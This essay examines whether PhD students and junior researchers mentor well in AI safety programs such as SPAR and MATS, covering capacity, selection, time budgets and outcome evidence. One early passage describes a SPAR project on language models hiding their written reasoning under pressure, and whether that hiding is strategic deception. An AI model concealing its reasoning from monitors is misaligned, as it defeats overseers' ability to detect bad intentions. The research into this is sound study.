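# Using PhD students and early-career researchers as mentors in AI safety research programs

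## How programs with junior mentors work and where they began

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field covers technical work on the systems themselves as well as policy, security and international agreements. It is young, and many students cannot join a relevant project at their own university, as SPAR, a training program for new researchers, pointed out in 2024. Programs like SPAR pair newcomers, called mentees, with a mentor who proposes a research project, picks the mentees for it and supervises their work.

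Established researchers can mentor only so many newcomers, so some programs add places by also accepting junior mentors. These are PhD students, recent graduates of research fellowships and people with comparable experience, who typically supervise for a few hours a week alongside their own work. People in the field disagree about whether junior mentors provide good enough mentoring and whether they choose research questions well.

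The main example is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. SPAR is a part-time, remote program run by Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and supports people entering AI safety. Each round includes three months of research. SPAR's mentors include professors and staff at leading AI companies as well as junior researchers, so its overall results don't measure junior mentoring alone.

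### A SPAR round from proposal to Demo Day

A SPAR round starts with mentor applications, which ran from November 5 to December 5, 2025 for the Spring 2026 round. Each applicant proposes a project that mentees can carry out in three months, working 5 to 20 hours a week each. The proposal must also include a "theory of change" that explains how the work would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

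One of the projects in that round came from Wen Xing, whom SPAR listed under MATS, a selective full-time fellowship in AI safety research. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers hope to catch bad intentions by reading it. But models can hide their reasoning under pressure, and Xing wanted to know whether a model that does so is deceiving strategically or just following instructions well. Xing planned to give models identical instructions to hide something, using harmless content in one case and harmful content in the other. If models complied less often only when the content was harmful, Xing would count that as a real sign of alignment. A mentee who joins such a project starts with a question and a method.

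SPAR's staff now decide which proposals to accept, and they announced their decisions for Spring 2026 on December 15. They typically look for mentors with research experience at the level of a late PhD student or a MATS participant. Under the 2024 guidelines, SPAR had no application process for mentors. The organizers hosted every proposal by default and wrote privately to people whose projects did not meet the criteria.

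Mentees applied next, from December 17 to January 14. They can apply to as many individual projects as they like, and each application is considered separately. In Fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR warns applicants that well-known mentors and prestigious organizations usually attract more applications. A little-known PhD student may well have fewer people to choose from than a professor does.

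Mentors alone choose their mentees, and they also decide what to ask in the application and how many people to take. A mentor who finds nobody suitable can drop the project; in its call for the Spring 2025 round, SPAR described proposals as "zero-commitment" until the mentor accepts someone. Mentees range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. SPAR does not require earlier research experience, and many mentees have none. Some mentors are also supervising for the first time, and they can be paired with mentees who have never done research. On its website for the Spring 2025 round, SPAR (2025) told senior people that they could gain extra capacity for their projects, and told more junior people that they could "try their fit for leading research".

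The research period ran from February 16 to May 16, 2026. Mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week to supervision. Over about thirteen weeks, that is 26 to 130 hours for the whole team, while each mentee works 65 to 260 hours. Mentors largely decide how to spend this time. The 2024 guidelines set a minimum of one hour a week and allowed anything from managing the project closely to advising students who ran it themselves.

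The mentor decides the research question and approach, and whether to change course or stop. SPAR's staff advertise the projects, handle the administration and advise mentors on managing applications. They can also pay for computing, software and other research expenses, and grants of up to $30,000 are available to projects by application. To keep mentees making progress, the staff require regular written reports, which in 2025 included a midterm and a final report.

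Each round leads up to Demo Day, an online conference where teams present their work. In *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025) announced more than 90 projects for the December 13, 2025 event, with prizes, ninety minutes of posters and an hour of short talks. The event also included a career fair with employers and other programs, among them MATS and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Being seen by people who hire is clearly part of the value to mentees. Teams may continue after the round officially ends, and SPAR says many do.

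### The Berkeley pilot and the case for junior mentors

Students started SPAR. Gabriel Mukobi founded Stanford AI Alignment while studying computer science at Stanford, and the group ran a Supervised Program in Alignment Research. Mukobi and Aaron Scher shared the program's materials with students at the University of California, Berkeley, who drew on them heavily and kept the name. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023) then ran a pilot in spring 2023 with 12 supervisors and 38 participants.

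The Berkeley organizers later explained why they thought the model could grow. University groups wanted to produce researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. They already had a widely copied introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals, but no equally common next step for technically strong students who had completed it. Research projects looked promising because many of the best students preferred research to other activities, and because their work gave some evidence of how they would do as researchers. Groups that had tried such projects on a small scale generally ran short of mentors and organizer time.

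Central administration across several universities was meant to ease both shortages. The Berkeley organizers also sought to widen the supply of mentors by reconsidering who could supervise. SERI MATS, as MATS was then called, kept "a very high bar for mentors", and well-established alignment researchers usually led its groups. The organizers believed that graduate students and some MATS scholars would also make good mentors if they had exciting project ideas and were willing to guide teams of undergraduates. They thought many talented people had projects ready to implement and would benefit from an easy way to direct a team of students on them.

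The organizers wrote that the model would scale if the application process could pick out capable students and if the administrators had the resources to help mentors with project management. Their argument also depends on the mentor's plan being "ready to implement". A graduate student with a worked-out plan mainly has to explain it and correct the mentees' work. If the plan fails in the fourth week, the student has to find a new one while a team waits, which is a case the organizers' argument does not cover.

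The organizers began preparing the pilot only about a month before the semester, approaching researchers in the Berkeley and San Francisco area. One organizer had expected three to five projects and was unprepared for a dozen. Mentors accepted 17 of the 34 Berkeley students who applied and 21 of the 62 outside applicants. They saw the Berkeley applications first, which gave those students an advantage. Most projects called for strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning, and successful applicants tended to have done machine learning research already. Their experience probably made them easier to supervise than a SPAR mentee today who is new to research.

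How junior were the 12 supervisors? The organizers listed them by affiliation and not by career stage:

| Affiliation in the organizers' list | Supervisors |
|---|---|
| SERI MATS, together with a university or research institute | Walter Laurito (FZI), Leon Lang (University of Amsterdam), Marius Hobbhahn (International Max Planck Research School), Asa Cooper Stickland (University of Edinburgh) |
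| UC Berkeley and its Center for Human-Compatible AI | Erdem Bıyık, Vivek Myers, Erik Jenner |
| FAR AI, a research nonprofit | Nora Belrose, Juan Rocamonde, Kellin Pelrine |
| Redwood Research, a research nonprofit | Joe Benton |
| Anthropic, an AI company | Zac Hatfield-Dodds |

The list doesn't show how many of the mentors were PhD students. Only Hobbhahn's affiliation indicates one, because the International Max Planck Research Schools are doctoral programs. Mentors listed at universities could be postdoctoral researchers, and those at nonprofits could be enrolled in PhD programs elsewhere. Going by affiliation, at most seven of the 12 belonged to the groups that the organizers wanted to bring in, and the other five worked at research organizations or an AI company. Because the pilot had this mix of mentors, its results are only partly evidence about graduate students as mentors.

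The organizers had hoped for such a mix. They expected the program to appeal to senior researchers as well, because mentors were completely free to choose how many mentees they took and which ones.

### From student groups to Kairos

One Berkeley organizer had done most of the work of the pilot, and the group had not applied for funding, so it could not immediately reimburse participants' computing costs. Student groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Georgia Tech ran the next phase together. SPAR's page for applicants, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, described a program that matched students around the world with advisors and took applications in two waves to suit universities on different calendars. By the Summer 2024 round, a small team outside the university groups had taken over, and the program was opening to non-students (SPAR, 2024).

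Kairos started in mid-2024 and, when it introduced itself publicly, named SPAR, then on its fifth iteration, as one of two existing programs it would house. It took over SPAR with the Spring 2025 round, for which *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) invited mentors in November 2024. SPAR has since grown about fivefold by its own count. In a funding announcement, Kairos (2026) said it planned to hire research managers, who help participants plan and keep to their work, to support newer or less experienced mentors. This plan revives one of the Berkeley organizers' 2023 conditions for growth, which was having administrators who could help mentors manage their projects.

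### MATS and other programs compared

MATS began with a single mentor. In December 2021, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (victor-w, 2021) reported on a six-week trial in which Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had done all the mentoring. One mentor's time limits how large such a program can grow. MATS has since added many mentors but still draws them largely from prominent organizations. For its Autumn 2026 fellowship, it advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others (MATS, 2026).

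MATS offers participants sharply different terms from SPAR's. MATS fellows in that round received $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus $8,000 a month for computing, and MATS covered housing, meals and travel. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes MATS as a full-time program in Berkeley and London. SPAR in 2025 called itself a volunteer program, and its mentees fit the work around a degree or a job. If MATS and SPAR participants go on to do different things, these terms or the way each program selects people could explain it as easily as the seniority of the mentors.

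A MATS scholar supervised by a senior researcher can also mentor newcomers in SPAR, sometimes within the same year. SPAR's list of 137 projects for Spring 2026 included such mentors alongside much more senior ones. Professors Dawn Song of Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT offered projects, as did Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind and Santiago Aranguri, a research scientist at the AI company Goodfire and a PhD student on leave from New York University. Affiliation is a poor guide to seniority, since a reader who saw only Goodfire's name beside Aranguri's would not have guessed that the doctorate was unfinished.

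AI Safety Camp resembles SPAR more closely. It is also part-time and online, and each team works on a project proposed by its lead, who acts as the mentor. Programs of this type can differ in how they divide work between organizers and mentors. The Berkeley organizers said that their counterparts at OxAI Safety Labs, an Oxford program, took a more active part in assigning project tasks. In the Berkeley pilot, the organizers left that to the mentors and spent little time on the projects in the middle of the semester. They later considered this a weakness because it made them less able to notice which projects were going off track.

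## Working out how much mentoring capacity junior mentors add

Mentoring capacity is the number of mentees a program can supervise at an acceptable standard. The argument for junior mentors is that a program with more mentors can take more mentees, but an extra project adds capacity only if suitable people join and the mentor supervises them adequately.

### SPAR's growth and the applicants it turns away

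SPAR offered 46 projects in Spring 2025. For Fall 2025, Kairos reported 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries. SPAR had expected "over 200" mentees when applications opened. Mentors decide how many people to take, so the staff can't fix the total in advance.

The Spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, and SPAR said it had not changed its admission bar for mentors. Many more people who met the bar were evidently willing to mentor. Part of the increase came from 11 projects in biosecurity, which SPAR had not covered before. The totals count junior and senior mentors together, so they don't show how much of the growth came from junior mentors.

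The number of mentee places may not have grown as fast as the number of projects. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants, cites a figure of more than 400 SPAR mentees without specifying the round. If that figure is for Spring 2026, the average team may have shrunk from about four mentees to about three.

Far more people want these places than get them. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the chance of getting a place in Fall 2025 depended on how many projects a person applied to:

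| Projects applied to | Applicants who got a place |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

At these rates, 309 mentees would imply very roughly 900 to 2,400 applicants. Applying widely probably helped, though people who send ten applications may also be keener or better prepared. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that those who get in may differ little from those who don't. If that is right, extra places would go to people about as capable as the current mentees.

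However, applicants don't spread evenly across projects. The least popular project in that round drew only five applications, so a mentor who wanted a team of four would have had almost no choice. Some new junior mentors will be in this position, and their projects may add only one or two places, or none if no applicant is suitable.

### Mentor hours per mentee

SPAR had 309 mentees across 80 projects in Fall 2025, an average of 3.9 per project. In the following round, it asked mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. At that rate, a Fall 2025 team would have had about 0.5 to 2.6 mentor hours per mentee each week.

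These figures may understate how much time mentees spend with their mentor, because teams can meet together. In a one-hour meeting of a four-person team, every mentee spends an hour with the mentor, though splitting the hour equally leaves only 15 minutes for each mentee's part of the work.

Individual projects can also differ from the average, because some have several mentors and others share a mentor with other projects. On SPAR's Spring 2026 list, Charles Martinet, who works on AI governance, offered six projects. If all six went ahead and Martinet gave them 10 hours a week in total, each team would get an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes a week.

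MATS has somewhat smaller teams. In its Winter 2024–25 program, MATS expected the median scholar to share a mentor with two other scholars, up from one in Summer 2024. SPAR's mentees are often less experienced than MATS scholars, so they probably need more supervision per hour of work.

### Places lost without junior mentors

The number of places SPAR would lose by accepting only senior mentors depends mainly on the share of projects that junior mentors lead. SPAR's list gives mentors' affiliations but not their career stages. In Spring 2026, 16 of the 137 projects (12%) had a mentor listed under MATS or Anthropic Fellows, a similar fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. The true junior share is probably higher, because many PhD students are listed under their universities. In the Fall 2025 round, 12% would be about 36 places.

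The table below shows the calculation for larger, hypothetical shares in Fall 2025. The calculation assumes that junior and senior mentors lead teams of the same size.

| Hypothetical junior share of projects | Projects left without junior mentors | Places lost if team size stays the same | Mentees per remaining project if all 309 stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 77 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 40 | 155 | 7.7 |
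| 75% | 20 | 232 | 15.5 |

The last column shows the effect of giving senior mentors bigger teams instead of cutting places. With a 50% junior share, the remaining teams would double in size and each mentee would get half as much mentor time, or about 0.3 to 1.3 hours a week if each mentor spends SPAR's 2 to 10 hours a week. A program can use junior mentors either to take more mentees or to give each mentee more attention.

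The result depends heavily on team size. If junior mentors led half the projects but took only two mentees each, excluding them would remove 80 places, not 155. Supervision quality also affects the result. If junior mentors supplied 155 places but one in five came with poor supervision, they would add only 124 places of mentoring capacity, and the other 31 mentees would have a project without adequate mentoring.

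Some people who lost a SPAR place would find one elsewhere. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists four other part-time, online fellowships, including AI Safety Camp, and describes all four as more selective than SPAR. If those programs are already full, a displaced SPAR mentee who gets into one takes another applicant's place, and the field still has fewer places overall.

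According to the guide, most people will need several part-time fellowships in a row before they have a strong enough result for a full-time one. Some of SPAR's places in any round may therefore go to people who have already been through a similar program, so a round may add fewer new researchers than it has places.

### Willing mentors, funding and jobs

MATS has had plenty of people who want to mentor. For Winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for about 223 scholars, while MATS expected to accept 80 scholars. MATS chose mentors largely on advisors' ratings, and it set the cut-offs partly to get highly rated mentors and partly to fit the number of scholars it wanted. Presumably some applicants weren't good enough and others would have been acceptable in a larger program, but the totals don't show how many were in each group.

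In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that AI safety organizations had too few senior people who could supervise others. Even with funding, a senior researcher could mentor only so many juniors before quality suffered, so many organizations hired only people who needed little supervision. MATS presented this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

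Both findings can be true because they concern different commitments. The 87 applicants wanted to mentor an average of 2.6 scholars each for a fixed period, in a program that selects its mentors and employs research managers. An employer needs somebody to supervise a new colleague for as long as the job lasts. A researcher may gladly take on the first commitment but lack the capacity for the second. Willingness to mentor is also weak evidence of ability, and some of the applicants may not have been senior.

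Money also limits how many fellows MATS can take. Under the terms it advertised for Autumn 2026, ten weeks of stipend and computing cost about $30,000 per fellow, before housing, meals and travel. At that rate, accepting the other 143 scholars whom mentors asked for in Winter 2024–25 would have cost more than $4 million. SPAR doesn't pay its mentees, and its largest grant, also $30,000, covers the research expenses of a whole project. An additional mentor is therefore much more likely to add places at SPAR than at MATS, where each place needs its own funding.

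However, more training places don't create more jobs. If employers lack supervisors, a larger SPAR could send more people to compete for the same jobs. It would ease the shortage only if its mentees needed less supervision afterwards, so that each senior researcher could take on more of them. Three months may not be long enough to show whether they do. Some of the organizations that MATS interviewed said that fellowship projects of this length are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

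A place with a junior mentor may also be worth less to a mentee who is looking for work. According to the same interviews, the strongest evidence for employers was having worked with a candidate directly or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. Most junior mentors don't have such a reputation yet, so their recommendation will probably carry less weight, even if they supervise just as well as a senior mentor.

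### What mentors give up and gain

A SPAR round takes 26 to 130 hours, and for a PhD student, much of that may be time they would otherwise spend on their thesis. Choosing mentees also takes time. At five minutes each, reading the 249 applications for the most popular Fall 2025 project would take about 21 hours.

In return, the mentor gets help with a project. A team of 3.9 mentees working 5 to 20 hours each supplies about 19 to 77 hours a week. Whether the mentor comes out ahead depends on how much the mentees get done:

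- A mentor who spends 10 hours supervising 19 hours of work gains research output only if the mentees achieve more than half as much per hour as the mentor would.
- If 2 hours of supervision are enough for 77 hours of work, the mentees need only about a fortieth of the mentor's productivity.

Beginners are likely to need more supervision, which brings their mentors closer to the first case. AI also changes the calculation. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that they were moving toward agents that build entire software features on their own. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. If an agent can run the experiments, a mentor gains less from a newcomer's help and has more reason to ask whether training newcomers is worthwhile in itself.

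Some mentors appear to find the exchange worthwhile. On SPAR's Spring 2026 list, Georg Lange proposed to extend an earlier SPAR project on AI agents that explain individual features inside language models. Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri proposed to continue a benchmark they had begun with previous mentees. SPAR says many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them, but it says so on a page meant to recruit mentors and gives no numbers. Mentors who regretted taking part would also be unlikely to appear on a later list.

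Mentoring may also benefit the field later, if junior mentors learn to supervise and become good senior mentors. When SPAR opened applications for Spring 2025, it argued that mentors develop "project management, leadership, and mentorship skills". These skills should be useful, since the MATS interviews showed growing demand for people who can facilitate research and manage projects across organizations.

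There is little evidence that this happens. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzed more than 600 fellowship alumni and found that 13 had moved directly between SPAR and MATS. That finding concerns participants, so it doesn't show whether mentoring made anyone a better mentor. None of the 12 supervisors in the 2023 Berkeley pilot appears on SPAR's Spring 2026 list, though they may well be mentoring elsewhere. A better test would follow SPAR's junior mentors for several years and compare them with similar applicants who proposed a project but found no suitable mentees.

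## Selecting junior mentors and checking their mentoring

Critics of junior mentoring worry that its quality varies too much. A program can reduce the variation by choosing mentors more carefully and noticing early when one is doing badly.

### SPAR's bar for mentors

In Spring 2026, SPAR usually required mentors to have at least as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or MATS scholar. Junior graduate students could also apply if their project was close to their existing research. Other applicants needed clear credentials for leading their project, and SPAR accepted undergraduates only in exceptional circumstances.

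SPAR had sounded more open in 2025, when it welcomed "various levels of experience" on its page for mentors and said it adjusted its standard for the proposal accordingly. For Fall 2025, it invited graduate students in general and did not require mentoring experience, though it promised guidance to new mentors. Yet when SPAR announced its Spring 2026 projects, it said the admission bar for mentors had not changed.

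Both can be true, because the 2026 wording describes a typical mentor and the 2025 wording describes the whole range of mentors. The detailed rules were almost the same in the two years, including the conditions for junior graduate students and undergraduates.

However, the average mentor can become less experienced even if the bar stays the same. This would happen if most of the mentors SPAR added for Spring 2026 only just met the bar. SPAR didn't say in its announcement how many proposals it had rejected or how experienced the new mentors were, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

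### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS relies on outside researchers to judge its applicants. For Winter 2024–25, it listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and worked with the 12 who were available. They came from research nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most rated only applicants whose research they knew something about.

The median applicant received four reviews. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted people with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some with ratings between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its advisors were biased. When deciding how many scholars to give returning mentors, MATS considered ratings from their previous scholars and research managers, who had seen them at work, while advisors may not have.

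MATS calls this process a "chain of trust" and published statistics about the advisors and mentors so that funders could trust it too. A commenter on MATS's account objected that such statistics don't help because, for example, knowing that an advisor has worked at a leading AI company reveals little about their judgment. The commenter wanted MATS to be more specific or, ideally, to publish names, so that individuals would be accountable.

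The objection is convincing in that outsiders can't assess the judgment of 12 unnamed people, but it doesn't show that those people chose badly. MATS said it couldn't reveal what an advisor had said about an applicant, but it could name the advisors and still keep their ratings private. If it did, applicants in a small subfield might guess who had rated them, and advisors might then be less frank.

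The same process would take a lot of reviewers' time at SPAR. Four reviews for each of its 137 Spring 2026 projects would total 548, not counting rejected proposals, while MATS needed about 350 for all 87 of its applicants. Advisors are also less likely to know a PhD student's work. SPAR could use outside reviews only for the least experienced first-time mentors and rely on mentees' ratings for returning mentors.

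### Research skill and mentoring skill

SPAR screens mentors for research experience, but good researchers can be poor mentors. A participant in MATS's summer 2023 program noticed that mentors there differed a lot. Some came to the office regularly and others almost never did. They varied in how quickly they answered messages, whether they commented on documents and how directly they told mentees what was going wrong. They also differed in expertise, management experience and connections. The participant thought programs had selected them far more for their research than for mentoring.

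PhD students have usually managed fewer people than professors and know fewer potential employers. But they may have more time for mentees, and they can give equally direct feedback. One of the most junior MATS mentors had done machine learning research for about four years, including a little over two in AI safety. This mentor told applicants that the lack of experience had disadvantages, but that mentees might get a more collaborative relationship and help with things like code review, which some senior mentors might be too busy to do.

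This was a prediction to help applicants choose, not a report on how the mentoring went. The mentor had also co-mentored two larger projects and advised about five people on smaller ones. A first-time SPAR mentor may never have supervised anyone.

*The undergraduate-postgraduate-faculty triad*, an exploratory study of one university research group, supports part of this account. Undergraduates found graduate students and postdocs more approachable than the professor who led the group. They also faced unrealistic expectations, and some of these junior mentors mentored better than others.

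Junior mentors' connections can also be useful. *Graduate Students* draws on surveys and interviews with 14 engineering undergraduates in a summer program. It describes graduate students as an important source of social capital (the help and information people get through relationships) for students planning research careers. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Programs can test some mentoring skills before a round starts. They could ask first-time mentors for a reference from a former mentee, or for written comments on a short draft with known mistakes. The comments would show whether the mentors spot problems and explain them clearly, but not whether they would keep doing so throughout the round.

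### A weekly time budget for four mentees

Even a skilled mentor needs enough time. SPAR's 2025 guidance expected mentors to hold a weekly team meeting, meet each mentee individually every week or two, answer messages regularly and keep track of everyone's tasks. The budget below assumes a one-hour team meeting, half-hour individual meetings and half an hour a week for messages and task tracking.

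| Mentor's weekly hours | Individual meetings | Time for meetings, messages and tracking | Time left for drafts and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every two weeks | 2.5 hours | None; half an hour short |
| 2 | Every week | 3.5 hours | None; 1.5 hours short |
| 6 | Every two weeks | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 6 | Every week | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

On these assumptions, a mentor with four mentees and two hours a week can't hold all the expected meetings, let alone read any work. If individual meetings are every two weeks, two hours are just enough for the meetings of a team of two, which leaves no time for reading. A mentor who spends six hours and meets everyone weekly has about 38 minutes per mentee to review drafts and code. This isn't much if the mentee works 20 hours a week, but it's enough to read a few pages or check the part of the code that produces the main result.

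Mentors can shorten their meetings or replace some with written comments. SPAR asks mentors to commit to a level of involvement in their proposal and advises them not to take more mentees than they can support. Before any mentor accepts a mentee, SPAR's staff could work out with each mentor how many mentees their time allows. A mentor with two hours and several excellent applicants would then know that taking four means giving up either meetings or reading.

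A PhD student's advisor may have a better idea of how much time the student can spare. In the UR2PhD program, graduate students mentor newcomers to computing research. The University of Waterloo's *UR2PhD Call for Graduate Mentors* requires applicants to get their faculty advisor's approval, but the advisor doesn't have to take part or provide funding. SPAR could ask for the same approval without adding much work for its staff.

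### Catching poor mentoring during a round

Problems can stay hidden for longer in a remote program. The MATS participant who compared mentors found that people could more easily hide a lack of progress from a mentor who never saw them in the office. Staff are probably also slower to notice when a remote mentor stops paying attention, because they don't see the meetings.

Missed meetings are the easiest warning sign to spot. Thin feedback is harder, since a team can meet every week and do nothing but exchange status updates. SPAR already requires regular written reports from mentees, and it could use them to check on mentors by asking:

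- How many meetings has your mentor held or canceled since the last report?
- How long did you wait for comments on your latest draft or code?
- What did you change because of those comments?

If several mentees on a team can't name anything they changed, someone should talk to the mentor. The first report should come by week three or four of a thirteen-week round, while there is still time to add another mentor or move mentees to a different team.

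General questions about satisfaction are less useful. In *Research mentoring and scientist identity*, a study of undergraduates and their mentors, students tended to rate their mentors very favorably. But the researchers recruited the students at a research conference, where most were presenting their work, and students with bad mentors may never have reached a conference. SPAR would have the same problem if it surveyed only the people who present at Demo Day, so it should also survey those who drop out.

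Programs can use an existing questionnaire, the Mentoring Competency Assessment, which covers skills such as communication, setting expectations and helping mentees become independent. *Revalidation of the Mentoring Competency Assessment to evaluate skills of research mentors* (Hyun, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) retested it on 1,626 mentors because the original sample had been small and mostly senior white male faculty. All the mentors in the new sample had taken part in mentor training, so SPAR's first-time mentors may still answer differently.

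Mentees on a team of three or four can't really give anonymous feedback, and they may need a recommendation from the mentor they are criticizing. They should be able to complain to a staff member who won't pass on their name without permission. Staff could wait until the round ends to show mentors their ratings, but they would have to act sooner on serious complaints.

A second mentor gives mentees someone else to ask and keeps the project going if the first becomes unavailable before a thesis deadline. SPAR allows mentors to share projects. Two mentors with two hours each can just about manage a team of four. If both attend the team meeting and they split the individual meetings, held every two weeks, they have half an hour left between them for reading. The research managers Kairos plans to hire could also give mentees someone to turn to.

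Some evidence supports having more than one supervisor. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related areas of physics and chemistry. Scientists who had several PhD supervisors went on to supervise more PhD students than those who had one. Very good and very bad outcomes were both more likely when the supervisors' expertise was more diverse. A PhD lasts much longer than a SPAR project, though, and a second SPAR mentor may be most useful as a backup.

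### What happens to SPAR's mentees

Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after participating in its programs. It had an AI agent search for former participants' current jobs and then checked the results by hand. Kairos calls the figure conservative. But the figure covers all of Kairos's programs, including its support for university groups, and doesn't separate out the people who had a junior mentor.

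Kairos believes its programs were the main reason for a large fraction of these careers. It cites surveys taken before and after its programs, and people who had no contact with other AI safety programs. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place, since some of those applicants may have found jobs anyway.

Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now start making a difference to the field within about five to nine months. For SPAR, that group might be the top tenth of mentees. A program could do well by this measure even if many other mentees had poor supervision.

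There is less evidence about the mentoring itself. The testimonials on SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* come from mentees SPAR chose to feature. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* recommends SPAR as the default entry point, but it compares programs by selectivity and career benefits and doesn't assess their mentors. Neither source gives an independent account of having a junior SPAR mentor.

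Splitting SPAR's results by mentor seniority would help, but well-known mentors have more applicants to choose from, so their mentees might get more jobs even if junior mentors supervised just as well.

### Evidence from other sciences

Universities have used junior mentors for much longer, and undergraduates in laboratories often work mainly with a graduate student or postdoc. Aikens, Sadselia and colleagues (2016) surveyed such students across the United States in *A Social Capital Perspective on the Mentoring of Undergraduate Life Science Researchers*. Students mentored only by a graduate student or postdoc reported positive outcomes, but those who also dealt directly with a professor reported better ones. Gains in thinking and working like a scientist were highest when the student, junior mentor and professor all interacted with each other.

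*Race and Gender Differences in Undergraduate Research Mentoring Structures and Research Outcomes* gives more detail on the same survey. The 842 respondents came from more than 50 research universities. In all 680 cases that the follow-up analyzed, the junior mentor worked with a professor. The student had direct contact with the professor in 443 of those cases and none in the other 237. All the data came from a single survey, so they can't rule out that professors spent more time with students who were already more experienced.

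These findings, the closest match for SPAR, suggest that junior mentoring can work and that some contact with a senior researcher may improve it. But even the students who had no contact with the professor had a mentor who did. A PhD student running a SPAR project may have an advisor with no interest in it, so SPAR's mentees could have less senior support than any of the 680 students.

A program that arranges contact with senior researchers should schedule it for everyone. In the survey, 72% of men and 61% of women had direct contact with the professor, and women met their professors less often. The data don't show why, but some students may be less comfortable asking for a meeting, and with a fixed appointment they wouldn't have to ask.

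Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, counted how many students each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 went on to train. They compared these counts with those from randomly rearranged family trees of mentors and students. For mentors who trained at least ten students over their career, students from the first third of that career went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

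This gives only limited support for using junior mentors. The mentors supervised doctoral students for years, whereas a SPAR mentor may still be a doctoral student. A program also can't select for young mathematicians who will go on to train ten students, because it can't identify them in advance. And the number of students someone trains is an indirect measure of success, although Malmgren and colleagues found that those who trained more students also tended to publish more.

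The pattern also does not show that younger mentors taught better. Malmgren and colleagues suggested that prolific mentors might spend less time on each student as they got older, but also that ambitious students might seek out these mentors early in the mentors' careers. The first explanation would be relevant to SPAR, where a junior mentor with one team may give it more attention than a senior mentor with many commitments.

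A program can also train its mentors. *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars* (Pfund, House and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomized trial with 283 pairs of mentors and mentees at 16 academic health centers. The researchers offered 144 of the mentors eight hours of training based on case studies and used the other 139 as a control group. Mentors rated their own skills on the seven-point Mentoring Competency Assessment before the training and three months after it. Ratings rose by 0.40 points in the trained group and 0.18 in the control group.

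Mentees saw less difference, and nearly all of them didn't know whether their mentor had been trained. Their ratings before and after did not differ significantly between the groups. But when mentees rated both periods at the end, those with trained mentors reported more improvement (0.35 points against 0.16). They were also more likely to notice at least two positive changes in their mentor's behavior (44% against 24%).

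The mentors in the trial were faculty members who had volunteered and had an average of 15 years' mentoring experience. Training might help SPAR's junior mentors more, because they have more to learn, or less, because the discussions drew on experience that beginners don't have. The trial did not test whether mentees produced better research or got better jobs.

A later trial, *A randomized controlled trial of mentoring interventions for underrepresented minorities* (2016), found even less benefit from mentor training. The training appeared to improve how well the relationship met mentees' basic psychological needs at two months, but the effect didn't last. A SPAR round takes only three months, so a short-lived improvement could still be worth having if mentors were trained just before the round.

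Eight hours of training is a lot to ask of some SPAR mentors. It equals four weeks of supervision for someone who commits two hours a week, though less than one week for someone who commits ten. The University of Waterloo requires new graduate mentors to take a training course, but those who return for more rounds don't have to repeat it.

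## Choosing projects for junior mentors and keeping them on course

Even with an attentive mentor, a mentee can spend three months on a question that wasn't worth asking. Critics of junior mentoring think this is more likely when the mentor is a PhD student. Such mentors have seen fewer projects fail, so they may miss early signs that a project is failing. They also need publications, so questions that will reliably yield a paper appeal to them even if the answers matter little. And they may be too slow to stop or change a project, especially if it is part of their thesis.

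Employers care a lot about this kind of judgment. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS identified research taste as perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the most elusive. MATS meant the ability to find promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities "without constant guidance". Many PhD students still get such guidance from an advisor, and a SPAR project may be the first one they direct alone. But the interviews didn't compare junior mentors with senior ones, and a professor can also cling to a favorite idea and have more funding to pursue it.

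SPAR gives mentors of any seniority some reason to prefer publishable questions. It tells prospective mentees that most projects lead to papers or preprints co-authored by mentees, and it awarded $7,000 in Demo Day prizes in one year.

### Easy problems across the field

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in AI safety work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

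Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who join a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice spends a few months trying to get AI models to reveal what they know, realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters, but funders can see his results much more easily than they can measure how those results affect humanity's survival.

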